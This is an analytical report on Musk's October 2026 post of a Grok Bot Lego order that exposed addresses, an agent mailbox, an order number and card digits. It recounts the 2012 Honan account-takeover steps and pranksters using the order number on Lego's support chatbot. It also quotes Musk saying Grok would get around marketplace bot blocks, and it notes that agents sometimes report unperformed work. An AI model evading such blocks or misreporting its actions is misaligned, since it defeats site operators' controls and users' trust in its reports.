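# Elon Musk's Grok Lego order and the personal details he posted with it, October 2026

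## Grok Bot, the Lego order and the post on X

In October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, had an AI system called Grok Bot buy five Lego Star Wars sets and posted the result on X, the social network that SpaceX owns. Grok Bot is a product of SpaceX's AI company, and Musk presented the purchase as proof of how easily it shops. His image showed the order confirmation, which lists the items, delivery address and payment method. He had not covered up the personal details. Within hours a stranger claimed to have cancelled the order, and by the next day news sites in the United States, Britain, Israel and China had reported the story.

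People have since argued about how sensitive the details were, whether anyone could tamper with the order, whether shoppers should give an agent a card at all, and how much one successful purchase proves. Most of the evidence is posts and screenshots on X. Musk, his critics and a few pranksters chose what to show, so the source of each post or screenshot matters.

### What Grok Bot is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. If a user asks an ordinary chatbot for a good Lego set, it produces a list, and the user still has to buy one. A shopping agent searches for the product and places the order.

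SpaceXAI, as the company then called itself, launched Grok Bot in beta on August 11, 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes "AI teammates" that have their own computer in the cloud, sign in to the tools a customer already uses, and "only come back when something needs your approval". The company pitched them for office work, with one Bot updating a sales team's customer records, another processing invoices that arrive in Gmail, and a third reproducing a software bug and filing the ticket. Buying toys involves much the same steps of opening a website, finding the right thing, filling in a form and submitting it.

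*A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026) explains that each user gets one cloud computer, a Linux virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one), which keeps its files and logins between tasks. The user can create several Bots, each with its own job, memory and screen. All the Bots share that computer, including its browser cookies and signed-in sessions, so any account that one Bot can reach, the others can reach too. Approval rules cover actions that require a person's involvement.

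According to TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*, Grok Bot stands out because its agents work through ordinary screens. Software that acts on another company's website usually goes through an API, a channel that the site's operator provides for programs. Grok Bot can use the pages built for people, so in principle it can order from a shop that has no arrangement with SpaceXAI. However, the user has to trust the agent with logins. TNW thought this was an awkward thing for SpaceXAI to ask, because its coding tool Grok Build had been uploading users' entire code repositories, including stored secrets.

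At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use Grok Bot, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the starting price at $120 a month. SpaceXAI added it to more plans on August 21 (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026) and opened it to large businesses on September 3, according to the dated list of announcements from SpaceXSI (2026), as the company is now called. Grok Bot was still in beta when Musk ordered his Lego. Version 1.0 came out three weeks later, on November 2, and SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) lists faster and more reliable browser use among the improvements since the beta.

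Musk had been encouraging people since the summer to give the beta access to their money. In August, an X user wrote that he was thinking of connecting Grok Bot to a bank account. Musk told him to try it and added, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026).

### Who owns Grok

Reports of the Lego order disagree about what the product is and whose it is, mostly because the names kept changing.

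"Grok" on its own is the name of a family of AI models and of the chatbot built on them, which dates from 2023 and is available inside X. Copes warns readers not to confuse that chatbot with Grok Bot. Musk made the two easy to confuse by writing "Grok @Bot" in his post, where @Bot is the agent's account on X, and part of the press dropped the second word. The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES*, for instance, describes Musk asking "the chatbot" to find and buy the sets, which a chatbot that only answers in text could not have done.

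The company behind both began as xAI, which Musk founded in March 2023. Two years later xAI took over X Corp., the company that runs X. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and the combined AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, is also behind Grok Bot. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase three days after Grok Bot's launch. Constellation Research considered Grok Bot the two companies' first joint product.

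The company's name changed again in the week before the Lego order. President Trump had called for replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on October 4 an X user asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change," according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's X account switched to the new name on October 10, the day before the Lego post. News coverage therefore uses three names for the same company. Engadget used SpaceXAI in September, in the headline of Godwin's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Is In Early Beta* (2026). On October 11, the Israeli news site ynet used xAI in *מאסק ביקש מגרוק להזמין לו לגו, וחשף את פרטיו האישיים* (גינזבורג, 2026). By October 15, Smith's *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (2026) used SpaceXSI. The company owns X and is owned by SpaceX, which Musk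 runs.

Musk was therefore advertising his own company's product on his own company's network, to more than 240 million followers.

### The order, step by step

Musk wrote on October 11 that he had told Grok Bot to look for "the most fun Lego Star Wars kits for young kids" and to order them. He ended the post with "As easy as that." If the post gives the whole instruction, he let the agent decide which sets to buy, how many, and how much to spend.

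The search is the least documented part. In his post, Musk does not name the sites Grok Bot consulted or the sets it rejected, or indicate how it judged what a small child would find fun.

The agent checked out on Lego's own website, where it needed a name, a delivery address and a means of payment. Musk did not explain in his post how it got the card. The afternoon before, he had told followers that they could photograph a card and drop the picture into the chat. A Bot can also buy through Stripe Link, a service that stores a shopper's payment details, according to the guide by Copes. The agent probably checked out as a guest. Grok Bot later reported that somebody had registered a Lego account with its e-mail address, which Lego would presumably have refused if the address already had an account.

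גינזבורג points out that the screenshot doesn't show whether Musk had to approve the payment. The agent may have gone from request to purchase on its own, or it may have stopped at the last step and waited for him to agree. Either would fit the product as SpaceXAI described it at launch, but they would be rather different demonstrations of it.

The result is better documented. The fullest description of the image comes from a column by 瓦砾村夫 (2026) on the Chinese portal ifeng, *马斯克公开购物截图泄露地址和邮箱，遭零零后公开嘲讽*. In its account, the image shows Musk's chat with Grok Bot, which includes Lego's order confirmation page for five sets. The total was $241.34, or about $48 a set, on an American Express card. Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026) and גינזבורג give the same number of sets, total and kind of card. All three accounts rest on what Musk chose to post, so they are not independent.

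Below the confirmation, Grok Bot had added that it would watch for Lego's shipping e-mails and forward the tracking number as soon as it arrived, and that Musk's son would have a great time with the sets. It could offer this because Lego's order messages went to the agent mailbox, Grok Bot's own e-mail account, rather than to Musk's. The follow-up is a fair example of what a persistent agent adds to a one-off purchase, because the cloud computer keeps running after the user closes the app.

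Anyone who opened the image could read Musk's name, a delivery address, a billing address, the address of the agent mailbox, the order number, and the brand and last four digits of the card.

Many headlines therefore used the word "doxxing", which means publishing details that identify or locate a person, usually against their will. Critics said Musk had doxxed himself, but Musk disputed that the details were significant.

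### Timeline, October 10 to 15

Some reports date the Lego post to Saturday night and others to Sunday. The ID of every post on X encodes the time of posting, and this one works out to 05:35 UTC on Sunday, October 11. That was 12:35 a.m. on Sunday in Texas, where SpaceXAI has its headquarters, and 10:35 p.m. on Saturday in California. The Texas time fits the "Saturday midnight" given by 瓦砾村夫. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers* (Landymore, 2026) says Musk recommended card photographs one day and posted the Lego order "the next day", which is correct in Texas time. In California time, both posts were on Saturday, eight and a half hours apart.

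The exact times below come from the posts' identification numbers, with Texas time in brackets.

- October 10, 21:04 UTC (Saturday, 4:04 p.m.): Musk posts that Grok Bot users can buy things by uploading a picture of their credit card.
- October 11, 05:35 UTC (Sunday, 12:35 a.m.): Musk posts the Lego order with the unedited confirmation.
- October 11, 08:59 UTC (3:59 a.m.): The YouTuber Enderman posts that he has cancelled the order, with screenshots of a chat with Lego's automated customer service.
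- October 11, 09:16 UTC (4:16 a.m.): International Cyber Digest, an X account about computer security, shares the image and mocks Musk's precautions.
- October 11, 12:07 UTC (7:07 a.m.): Musk replies to Enderman that the order still stands.
- October 11, later in the day: Musk posts a second Grok Bot screenshot, which 瓦砾村夫 describes. In it the agent reports that all five sets are still on the order and that Lego lists it as "In Warehouse".
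- October 12: The company starts selling one plan that covers Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of X, as announced in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026).
- October 12: IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026) carries Musk's denial that the address is his home. It is the site's second article on the order that day.
- October 13: Landymore reports that imitators of Enderman now claim to have changed the order too.
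- October 15: The car site Jalopnik is still covering the post, in the article by Marquis (2026), in *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App*.

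## What Musk said in his defence and what his critics said

Musk left the post up and argued with the people who mocked it. He wrote at least three replies on October 11 and then posted the second Grok Bot screenshot. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Elon Musk be akarta mutatni, milyen menő a Grok* (2026) that the original image was still on X two days later.

### Musk's defence

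Musk said that Grok Bot had done the job, that the address was already public, that he did not live there, and that nobody had cancelled the order.

Even hostile writers accept that Grok Bot completed the order. Landymore, who ridiculed the exercise, granted that it "at least showed that Grok could, in fact, use your credit card". Musk may also have been answering a specific objection. On the Russian-language Israeli site IsraelInfo, Жуковская (2026), in *Илон Маск показал на личном примере, как не надо делать подарки сыну*, links the order to an argument about his earlier post on card photographs. A commenter had objected that online marketplaces, including Amazon, blocked chatbots. Musk replied that Grok would find a way around the blocks and, by her account, ordered the Lego to prove it. If so, completing a checkout on Lego's website was a relevant reply, at least for that shop.

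Musk replied that the address "has already been doxxed multiple times," according to Raw Story, and added, "I don't live there. That's where my security team receives mail." 瓦砾村夫 places this reply under Musk's own Lego post. Musk also told International Cyber Digest, the security account that had mocked him, that the address is where he gets his mail, according to גינזבורג, who gives the reply in Hebrew. The two replies are compatible, since his security team may handle his mail.

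If all of this is true, Musk has a reasonable case. Anyone who seriously wanted the address could already have found it. A stranger who turned up would meet guards, and an unwanted parcel would go to staff who handle them as part of their job.

But the claim about earlier leaks rests on Musk's word. In Benin, Amoussou (2026), in *Elon Musk révèle involontairement ses données personnelles*, attributes it to him. PCWPlus goes further and reports as fact that the details had leaked several times. Neither identifies an earlier leak. Musk's replies also made the address more reliable than any old leak could have been. Someone who finds an address in a leaked list has to wonder whether it is right or out of date. Musk published this one on a current order in his own name and then explained who collects the mail. An X user whom Raw Story quotes saw the joke: "Doxxed himself then issued a correction,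 elite opsec tbh." (Opsec is short for operational security, the practice of keeping useful details away from an opponent.)

Musk also referred only to "that address" in his denial, although the image showed both a billing address and a delivery address. He presumably meant the delivery address, because he was talking about mail. In the replies quoted in the press, he doesn't say whether he has the same arrangement at the billing address.

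Musk made his last claim in a reply to Enderman, the YouTuber who had announced cancelling the order. According to 瓦砾村夫, Musk wrote that the address was not his home and the order still stood, and added a clown emoji. He then asked Grok Bot to check, and posted its answer with a laughing face. Grok Bot reported that it had just looked at Lego's order page and the order was intact.

This is better evidence than a bare denial because it describes a specific page at a specific stage of the order, but it comes from Musk's own product, in a screenshot he chose. The same message also weakens the rest of his defence, that he had revealed nothing that mattered. In it, Grok Bot reported that prank e-mails were flooding the agent mailbox because Musk's post had shown its address and the order number to millions of people. Grok Bot added that it was ignoring them all.

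### The charge of carelessness

International Cyber Digest mocked Musk's precautions, writing, "OPSEC level: broadcasting my home address and order details to 242 million followers." The YouTuber Matt Lowne wrote, "Did he just dox himself lmao." Matt Royer, a Democratic strategist who had already made fun of the card-photograph post, wrote of the Lego order, "And then to prove it, Elon just....doxxed himself???" Along with his claim of a cancellation, Enderman wrote, "don't share your info online guys." Raw Story's article includes all four posts.

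These jokes don't explain what harm could follow, but there is a serious argument behind them, and most of it holds even if Musk doesn't live at the addresses shown. The addresses, the order number and the card digits added nothing to the demonstration. He could have shown the five sets, the total and the words confirming the order, and covered the rest in a few seconds. PCWPlus adds that a man who develops AI shouldn't be casual about online security in his daily life, especially while promoting his own product.

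In response to the denial, Ginzburg argues that publishing a physical address linked to Musk is unwise even if he never goes there, because the people who handle its deliveries would have to deal with whatever arrives. She reports no sign of a concrete threat and calls the risk needless.

If there was a mistake, it was Musk's and not the agent's. The Yeshiva World points out that the details came from a screenshot he posted, with no reported breach of Grok. A reader commenting on רוזן's *טעות גורלית* (2026), an article on the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat, similarly argued that the problem would have been identical if Musk had ordered the Lego himself and then shared the confirmation. This clears Grok Bot of the leak but is a weaker defence of Musk, who was asking followers to rely on his judgement about where to put their card details.

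Some critics mocked Musk's parenting rather than his handling of privacy. Жуковская reports that Lego fans on Reddit called him a terrible father for not knowing which sets his son would like.

Marquis reports that Musk has 241.7 million followers. International Cyber Digest's figure of 242 million looks like a rounding of that number, and several other articles say "more than 240 million". Many followers never see a given post, but רוזן's headline says Musk exposed his address to hundreds of millions of people. Landymore calls Enderman's post "mega viral" without giving a number.

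### The comparison with the jet account

Aaron Fritschner, chief of staff to the Democratic congressman Don Beyer, accused Musk of inconsistency. He wrote that Musk had banned journalists for "discussing an account that tracked publicly available flight information" and had called that "doxxing", but had now posted a screenshot that "apparently includes his own home address and billing address".

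The episode dates from December 2022, when X was still called Twitter and Musk had owned it for less than two months. Twitter suspended @ElonJet, an account where a student, Jack Sweeney, posted the movements of Musk's private jet using public flight data. It also introduced a rule against sharing another person's live location. The next day it suspended several journalists who had covered this, including reporters from The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN. Musk accused them of revealing where he was in real time. He let most of them back within days, after polling Twitter's users.

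Musk has two decent answers to Fritschner. First, Sweeney published information about Musk over his objections, while in October 2026 Musk published his own. Plenty of people give out their phone number but would be furious if a stranger posted it. Second, Musk's 2022 complaint was about live location. A stalker can use a flight tracker to find out which airport to drive to this evening, whereas the mailing address, if Musk has described it correctly, leads to his security staff.

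Both answers are incomplete. Musk could consent to the exposure for himself, but not for the staff who open the mail. An address also stays useful until the occupants move, whereas a jet's position goes out of date within hours.

Fritschner's comparison is strongest on a point he makes only in passing, with the words "publicly available". Sweeney's defenders argued in 2022 that anyone could already look up the flights, and Musk did not accept that as an excuse. In 2026 he offered much the same excuse for his own post, saying that the address had been public for a while. He could reconcile the two positions by arguing that earlier publication excuses only people who post their own details. But then his consent justifies the post, and the earlier leaks hardly matter.

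### The drug test of June 2025

The charge that Musk had done this before has much less evidence to support it. Raw Story, citing The Daily Beast, says he accidentally doxxed himself in June 2025 when he posted drug test results to rebut reports that he used drugs. Its one-sentence account doesn't specify which details he exposed, so readers can't compare the seriousness of the two posts.

The similarity between the two incidents may still suggest a pattern. Both times, Musk published a document to prove a point, and it contained more information than he needed. His explanation about the security team's mail applies only to the Lego order. But two incidents in sixteen months are weak evidence of a pattern for someone who posts as often as he does.

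### The press coverage

At least eleven outlets in six countries covered the order between October 11 and 15. Most treated it as a comic story about a boast that went wrong.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) made the clearest error about the address, stating in its full headline that Musk had accidentally exposed his "Email And Home Address". It appeared on the morning of October 12, about eighteen hours after Musk had told Enderman that he didn't live there. The site's second article, published eight hours later, put the denial directly under the headline. International Cyber Digest had also written "home address", but before Musk replied to it.

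| Date | Source | Country | Angle of the headline | Treatment of the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 11 | גינזבורג | Israel | Musk asked for Lego and exposed his details | Reports the denial and disputes its force |
| Oct 11 | Raw Story | US | Trolls mock Musk for doxxing himself | "Full address" in the headline, denial in the text |
| Oct 11 | 瓦砾村夫 | China | A young X user mocks Musk over a leak | Reports the denial |
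| Oct 11 | The Yeshiva World | US | An AI demonstration backfires | Reports the denial |
| Oct 11 | רוזן | Israel | A fateful mistake | "His address" in the headline, denial in the text |
| Oct 11 | Жуковская | Israel | How not to give a son presents | Leaves out the denial |
| Oct 12, morning | IBTimes UK | UK | A demonstration exposes private details | "Home Address" in the headline |
| Oct 12, afternoon | IBTimes UK | UK | Trolls mock Musk over a receipt | Denial under the headline |
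| Oct 13 | PCWPlus | Hungary | Musk shows off Grok and publishes his data | Reports the denial |
| Oct 13 | Landymore | US | An embarrassing stunt backfires | Stresses the order number, e-mail and card digits |
| Oct 14 | Amoussou | Benin | Musk reveals his data involuntarily | Reports the denial |
| Oct 15 | Marquis | US | A "Brain Genius" posts private information | Headline names the e-mail address and card digits |

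A more common mistake was to treat the e-mail address as Musk's. Landymore lists "his email" among the exposed details, and IBTimes UK also attributes the address to Musk. It was the agent's mailbox, which matters in judging the leak because strangers who wrote to it reached the agent.

PCWPlus makes two claims that the other accounts don't support. It reports that Musk photographed both sides of his card for the purchase, but he had only recommended the method to others. It also describes the addresses as blurred but readable, while other reports describe an unedited image. Landymore describes Musk as "outraged" and writes that he "fumed" at Enderman. Musk may have been angry, but his reply ended with a clown emoji and his follow-up included a laughing face.

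Several writers also assumed that Musk had exposed the details by accident, and IBTimes UK and Amoussou both said so in their headlines. In the replies that the press quotes, Musk doesn't call it an accident. He argues that the address was harmless, which he might have written whether he had posted it by mistake or had noticed it and not cared.

Hardly anyone did original reporting. Raw Story, Amoussou and PCWPlus worked from posts on X and carry no comment from Lego, the one party with independent records of the order. The Yeshiva World cites a privacy policy "described in the report" without naming the report. Its article closely follows גינזבורג's, including the passage on deleted conversations and the caution about who approved the payment, so it is probably a rewrite of hers or of a shared source. The dozen articles therefore provide far fewer than twelve independent confirmations. Amoussou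 was more careful than most and said the stories of strangers altering the order were unconfirmed.

### The facts in dispute

Both sides agree that Musk posted the image, that people could read the details in it, and that Grok Bot placed an order. Musk denies that the delivery address is his home, and the critics who called it his home offered no evidence beyond the order itself. It is also unclear whether the address had leaked before, though a single dated example would settle that. Nobody has established what the billing address is, or whether Musk noticed either address before he posted.

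The accounts conflict most sharply over whether the order was cancelled. Enderman announced that he had cancelled it. Musk replied that it still stood, and later posted Grok Bot's check in support. Lego could settle the question from its records.

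## Which details were exposed and what a stranger could do with them

The image showed at least eight kinds of personal detail, though Musk and his critics argued mainly about one address. The billing address and the last four card digits got less attention, but in 2012 those two kinds of detail were enough for hackers to take over a journalist's Apple account.

### The details, one by one

גינזבורג and The Yeshiva World give the longest lists of exposed details. Neither list includes a full card number, an expiry date, a security code, a password or a phone number. 瓦砾村夫 adds the recipient's name and the agent's remark about the child.

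| Detail | Reports that mention it | Use to a stranger on its own | Use in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 瓦砾村夫 | None, since Musk posted the image himself | Ties the other details to him |
| Shipping address in Austin | גינזבורג, 瓦砾村夫, The Yeshiva World, רוזן, PCWPlus, Raw Story | Sending things there or turning up | With the items, shows what parcel the staff expect |
| Separate billing address | גינזבורג, The Yeshiva World, רוזן, PCWPlus | The same, at a second place | With the card digits, may pass as proof of identity |
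| E-mail address | גינזבורג, 瓦砾村夫, The Yeshiva World, Landymore, IBTimes UK, Marquis | Writing to the agent | With the order number, makes a fake message from Lego plausible |
| Order number | All of these except Marquis | Little outside Lego | With the name, a way to approach Lego's support chatbot as Musk |
| Card brand and last four digits | גינזבורג, The Yeshiva World | Cannot pay for anything | With the billing address, may pass as proof of identity |
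| Items and total | גינזבורג, 瓦砾村夫, The Yeshiva World, רוזן, Raw Story | Almost none | Helps a caller sound like the shop or the bank |
| Remark about the child | 瓦砾村夫 | Shows that the gift was for Musk's son | Gives a caller a personal subject to mention |

Raw Story and 瓦砾村夫 mention only the card's brand, while Landymore, PCWPlus and Marquis mention only its last four digits. These accounts are compatible.

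The remark about the child has the least evidence behind it. 瓦砾村夫's paraphrase uses a nickname for the boy, and Musk's own post doesn't say which child the sets were for, so the agent probably named him. The name is no secret because Musk's children are famous, but the boy had no say in whether his present was used as an advertisement.

### Whose e-mail address it was

The e-mail address was Grok Bot's, although several reports call it Musk's. The part after the @ sign, which 瓦砾村夫 reproduces, is the domain of Grok Bot's own mail service. Grok Bot also called the address "my inbox" when it complained about the prank e-mails.

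Mistaking the agent's mailbox for Musk's personal e-mail address makes the leak sound worse than it was. People often use their personal address as the username for their bank, shops and social media, and password resets go to it. The agent's mailbox serves those purposes only for accounts that somebody has opened with it. Strangers could write to the agent, but they did not learn which address Musk uses for anything else. Shopping through an agent with a separate mailbox has a modest privacy advantage, because the shop never gets the customer's own e-mail address.

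### Whether Musk blurred anything

Only PCWPlus mentions a blur, and it says the addresses were still readable. Landymore writes that Musk didn't censor the screenshot at all, IBTimes UK calls the information "unredacted", and 瓦砾村夫 says everything was in plain view.

The image was probably unedited, and PCWPlus may have worked from a copy that somebody else had blurred before passing it on.

Whether Musk blurred the addresses badly or not at all affects how one judges him more than what strangers could do, since they could read the addresses either way. A bad blur would mean he had noticed the addresses and wanted to hide them, which would undercut his claim that they were harmless. PCWPlus advises its readers not to post personal information even when they have covered it. That is stricter than necessary for a solid block but sensible for a blur, which can leave enough of the letter shapes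 to read.

### Why four digits cannot pay for anything

An American Express number has fifteen digits. The first two are 34 or 37, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other fourteen by a published formula. A stranger who knows the last four digits still has to guess the nine in the middle. That gives two billion combinations across the two prefixes, and the check formula eliminates nine in ten, leaving about 200 million.

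An online shop normally also asks for the expiry date and the four-digit code on the front of the card. If the card could expire in any of the next 60 months, there are 200 million × 60 × 10,000 possible combinations, or about 120 trillion. Knowing which number ranges the issuer uses would reduce this, but still leave far too many to try at a checkout.

Shops can therefore show the last four digits fairly safely, and they do so to let customers with several cards know which one they used. US law lets shops print up to five digits on a paper receipt.

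The last four digits of a card become a risk when a company uses them to check who is calling. They are convenient to ask for because the customer can provide them and the support employee can already see them on screen, whereas the company doesn't want its staff to see the full number. But the last four digits are also on receipts, in order e-mails and, in Musk's case, on X.

### The attack on Mat Honan

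The best-known victim of this practice is Mat Honan, a journalist at the technology magazine Wired. On August 3, 2012, hackers who liked his three-character Twitter username set out to take it. Honan (2012), in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, reconstructed the attack with the help of one of them, in return for a promise not to press charges. They worked their way from one company to the next:

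1. Honan's Twitter profile linked to his website, where they found his Gmail address.
2. They entered it on Google's account-recovery page, which displayed his backup address with most of the letters masked. They could still guess it, and its ending showed that he had an Apple account.
3. They got his billing address from the public registration record of his website.
4. They phoned Amazon as Honan, gave his name, e-mail address and billing address, and added a new credit card to his account. The card didn't have to be real. When Wired repeated the trick, it used a made-up number that satisfied the check formula.
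5. They phoned Amazon again and said they had lost access to the account. The card number they had just added now counted as proof of identity, and Amazon let them add a new e-mail address. They had a password reset sent there, logged in and read the last four digits of Honan's real card.
6. At 4:33 p.m. they phoned Apple. The caller couldn't answer Honan's security questions, but he had the billing address and the four digits, and Apple issued a temporary password.

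The rest took under half an hour. They used the Apple mailbox to reset the Gmail password, then used Gmail to reset the Twitter password at 5:02. They also erased Honan's iPhone, iPad and MacBook to stop him from getting back in. He had no backup of the laptop, which held the photographs of his daughter's first year.

Apple said that its staff had not completely followed its internal policies, but its support line had twice told Honan that the billing address and card digits were sufficient. One employee said, "That's really all you have to have to verify something with us." Wired then got into another account by the same method.

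Musk's image contained both facts that Apple accepted, so in 2012 a stranger who had it could have skipped steps 3 to 5, including both calls to Amazon. The stranger would still have needed the e-mail address of the Apple account, but the image showed only the agent mailbox. The card would also have had to be one that Apple had on file, and Musk may well use a different card there, or none.

### What support desks ask for now

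Both companies closed the hole within days. Amazon stopped letting customers change account information by phone, and Apple stopped issuing passwords by phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple, Amazon Close Holes that Allowed Honan Hack*. Apple promised to require stronger proof of identity from callers once phone resets resumed, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2012).

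For account recovery, Apple now relies mostly on devices and phone numbers that the owner registered beforehand. A user guide on Apple's support forum, *Account Recovery thoroughly explained*, lists four methods in order of preference: using a device that is already signed in, receiving a code on a trusted phone number, getting a code from a contact chosen in advance, and, as a last resort, going through a formal recovery process.

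That process is automated and can involve a waiting period. In another thread, *How Do I Get a Online Staff to help me*, a user explains that contacting Apple won't speed it up or bypass it. An employee who wanted to help a persuasive caller would therefore have much less power to do so than in 2012.

Some older accounts still have security questions. A reply in *Forgot Apple ID security questions; how to reset?* (2026) says their owners can keep using the questions but get no direct support if they forget the answers. For such accounts, *I cannot change security questions* (2021) quotes Apple as requiring proof of identity and "other carefully selected criteria", without saying what these are. All four threads contain advice from users, not statements by Apple, but the users agree that a caller can't simply talk an employee into handing over an account.

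The Honan attack therefore no longer works against Apple. Many other companies still ask a caller for a postcode and the last four digits of a card before they discuss an order. That may be reasonable if the worst result is a misdirected parcel, but it is dangerous if the employee can also change the e-mail address on the account, as Amazon's could, because the caller can then use one weak check to get past a stronger one elsewhere.

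### Several details together

Normally only the buyer, the shop and the bank know what somebody ordered, what it cost and which card they used, so a caller who knows these details sounds like one of them. For example, someone who had read the details on X could ring Musk's office, claim to work for American Express, mention the Lego charge and the card's last four digits, and ask for a security code, supposedly to stop a fraud.

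The publicity gives Musk some protection. Anyone in his office who followed the news would know that these details were public, and so would many people at Lego and American Express. The trick would work better on a hotel clerk or a junior employee at a delivery company, who may never have seen the post.

The billing address and last four card digits could also help a thief who already had Musk's full card number in a list from an earlier data breach. The digits would identify his card in the list, and the billing address would help at shops that check it against the bank's records. Nobody has reported that his card was in such a list.

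Some of the details stay useful to a stranger longer than others. The order number matters little once the parcel has arrived. Musk can make the card digits useless by phoning for a new card, but changing the address where his staff receive mail is far more trouble. Deleting the post would have helped only a little after the first few hours, because other users had copied the image and some news reports had reprinted details from it.

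### The people at the mailing address

Musk says staff receive his mail at the shipping address, so any danger there falls mainly on them. גינזבורג says people might flood the address with unwanted letters and parcels, or someone might send something suspicious or dangerous.

A flood of unwanted parcels is much more likely than a dangerous parcel, and would mostly be a nuisance. Strangers had already sent prank e-mails to the agent mailbox, but fewer people would bother with parcels, which cost money to send and can be traced. A dangerous parcel would be much more serious, but because Musk is so famous, a security team presumably screens his mail already.

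The post exposed the address to people who would never have searched for it and revealed that the staff were expecting a delivery from Lego. The extra risk was probably small.

גינזבורג and The Yeshiva World reported no specific threat, but they published on October 11, and the ynet article appeared only about seven hours after Musk's post, too early for anything sent by mail to have arrived. Security teams also have good reasons to keep threats quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none came later.

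## Whether strangers could change the order

The order number was useful only for dealing with Lego, and strangers tried to use it within hours. The best-known attempt was by Enderman, who is 20 and has about 154,000 followers on X, according to 瓦砾村夫. He announced that he had cancelled the order, but his two screenshots of a chat with Lego support don't show that it was cancelled.

### Enderman's chat with Lego's chatbot

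Lego says its support chatbot, Sophia, can help with many topics or connect a customer to a human "LEGO expert". In the chat that 瓦砾村夫 describes, Enderman said he wanted to cancel an order, and Sophia called him Elon. Enderman then gave the order number from Musk's image. Sophia soon answered that it had passed the request to a dedicated team and that the result would come by e-mail.

So Enderman had put a request in a queue. Raw Story's text accurately said he "appeared to use Musk's order number to request a cancellation", but its headline quoted his larger claim. Landymore also hedged, using the word "supposedly".

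The friendly greeting is weak evidence that Sophia had looked up Musk's order. If the column shows the chat in sequence, Sophia was already calling Enderman "Elon" before it had the order number, so it had probably just picked up a name that Enderman typed in.

Enderman may never have learned the result. The column doesn't specify which address Lego would write to. If Lego used the one on the order, its answer went to the agent mailbox, which Grok Bot could read but Enderman couldn't.

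The screenshots are also the only evidence that the chat took place. They are plausible, since support chatbots normally take down requests and forward them, but screenshots are easy to fake and Lego hasn't confirmed these.

### Grok Bot's check of the order page

Musk denied the cancellation at 8:07 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, about three hours after Enderman's post. That was early to be certain, since Lego's US phone lines open at 10 a.m. on Sundays. The team that handles the chatbot's requests may keep different hours, but quite possibly nobody had read the cancellation request yet.

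Grok Bot's check, which Musk posted later that day, is better evidence. It found all five sets still on the order. In 瓦砾村夫's Chinese translation, Grok Bot added that, according to Lego's explanation of the "In Warehouse" status, nobody could cancel or change the order any more.

This matches Lego's guide to order statuses, which describes an "In Warehouse" order as getting ready to ship and says that Lego "won't be able to cancel or make any changes". Cancelled orders are marked "Canceled", and orders that Lego has partly shipped and partly cancelled have a separate status. If Enderman's request had gone through, Grok Bot should have found one of those two statuses.

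The rules differ slightly between regions. According to the North American version of Lego's *Deliveries, Returns and Cancellations*, customers can cancel online until any item reaches the warehouse. After that, they can still ask Lego to cancel individual items that haven't reached it. In another regional version, Lego adds that its staff can't cancel the order at that stage either.

The timing also suggests that the order was in the warehouse at some point on Sunday. Lego ships in-stock items on the next business day when a customer orders by noon Eastern time. Musk had placed his order by 1:35 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, so it was due to leave on Monday, or on Tuesday if the warehouse closed for Columbus Day.

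The check could still be wrong, because AI agents sometimes report work they haven't done. Grok Bot's explanation of the status matches Lego's guide, but the guide is public, so the agent could have known the wording without opening the order. Still, the order very probably survived, because Enderman's evidence is only a promise to consider a request, and Grok Bot's report describes the order some hours later.

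It is less clear why the request failed. Somebody at Lego may have noticed that the customer wasn't Musk, in which case the company's checks worked. Or the order may have already reached the warehouse, too late to be changed, before anyone read the request. If so, the same request might have succeeded soon after checkout.

None of the press coverage includes a statement from Lego that settles whether strangers could change the order, or a report that the sets arrived. Lego says the warehouse stage usually takes up to 48 hours, so the parcel should have left by the evening of October 13 unless the warehouse was unusually busy.

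### The imitators

Enderman's post inspired others. Landymore describes a joker who posted that he had used the same support chatbot to restore Musk's cancelled order and place 400 more orders for the same product. He also claimed to have changed the delivery address to Little St James, the Caribbean island once owned by the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The only support for these claims is the joker's own post. Landymore repeats them without confirming them, and the joker's choice of island suggests he didn't expect people to take him very seriously.

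The first claim can be true only if Enderman's is, because nobody can restore an order that Lego never cancelled. If both were true, Grok Bot would have found the order intact, as it reported. But Lego would have had to cancel the order for one stranger and reinstate it for another, all on a Sunday. A much simpler explanation is that Lego did neither.

The 400 extra orders are harder to believe. At the price of the original, they would have cost about $96,500, and the image didn't show a full card number to pay with. Lego also limits how many of most sets one household can buy, counts all of the household's orders towards the limit, and may cancel an order that exceeds it. Lego says that every order goes through routine security checks, and that an automated system occasionally cancels one for security reasons.

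Grok Bot's check doesn't rule out the extra orders, since it covered only one order page and may have come before the joker's post. But Lego normally sends a confirmation e-mail within a few hours of an order. If the extra orders had used the same e-mail address, hundreds of confirmations would have reached the agent mailbox, and somebody would probably have mentioned them.

As for the island, Lego won't change a delivery address once any item in the order has reached the warehouse. Grok Bot's message listed the sets, the total and the status but not the address, so it doesn't rule out an earlier change. There is no evidence that the address was changed.

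The person who made the joke may still have had a real chat with Sophia. A support chatbot can report a change that was never made in the order system, so even a genuine screenshot of one agreeing to send 400 orders to an island wouldn't prove that any order had changed.

### What an order number proves

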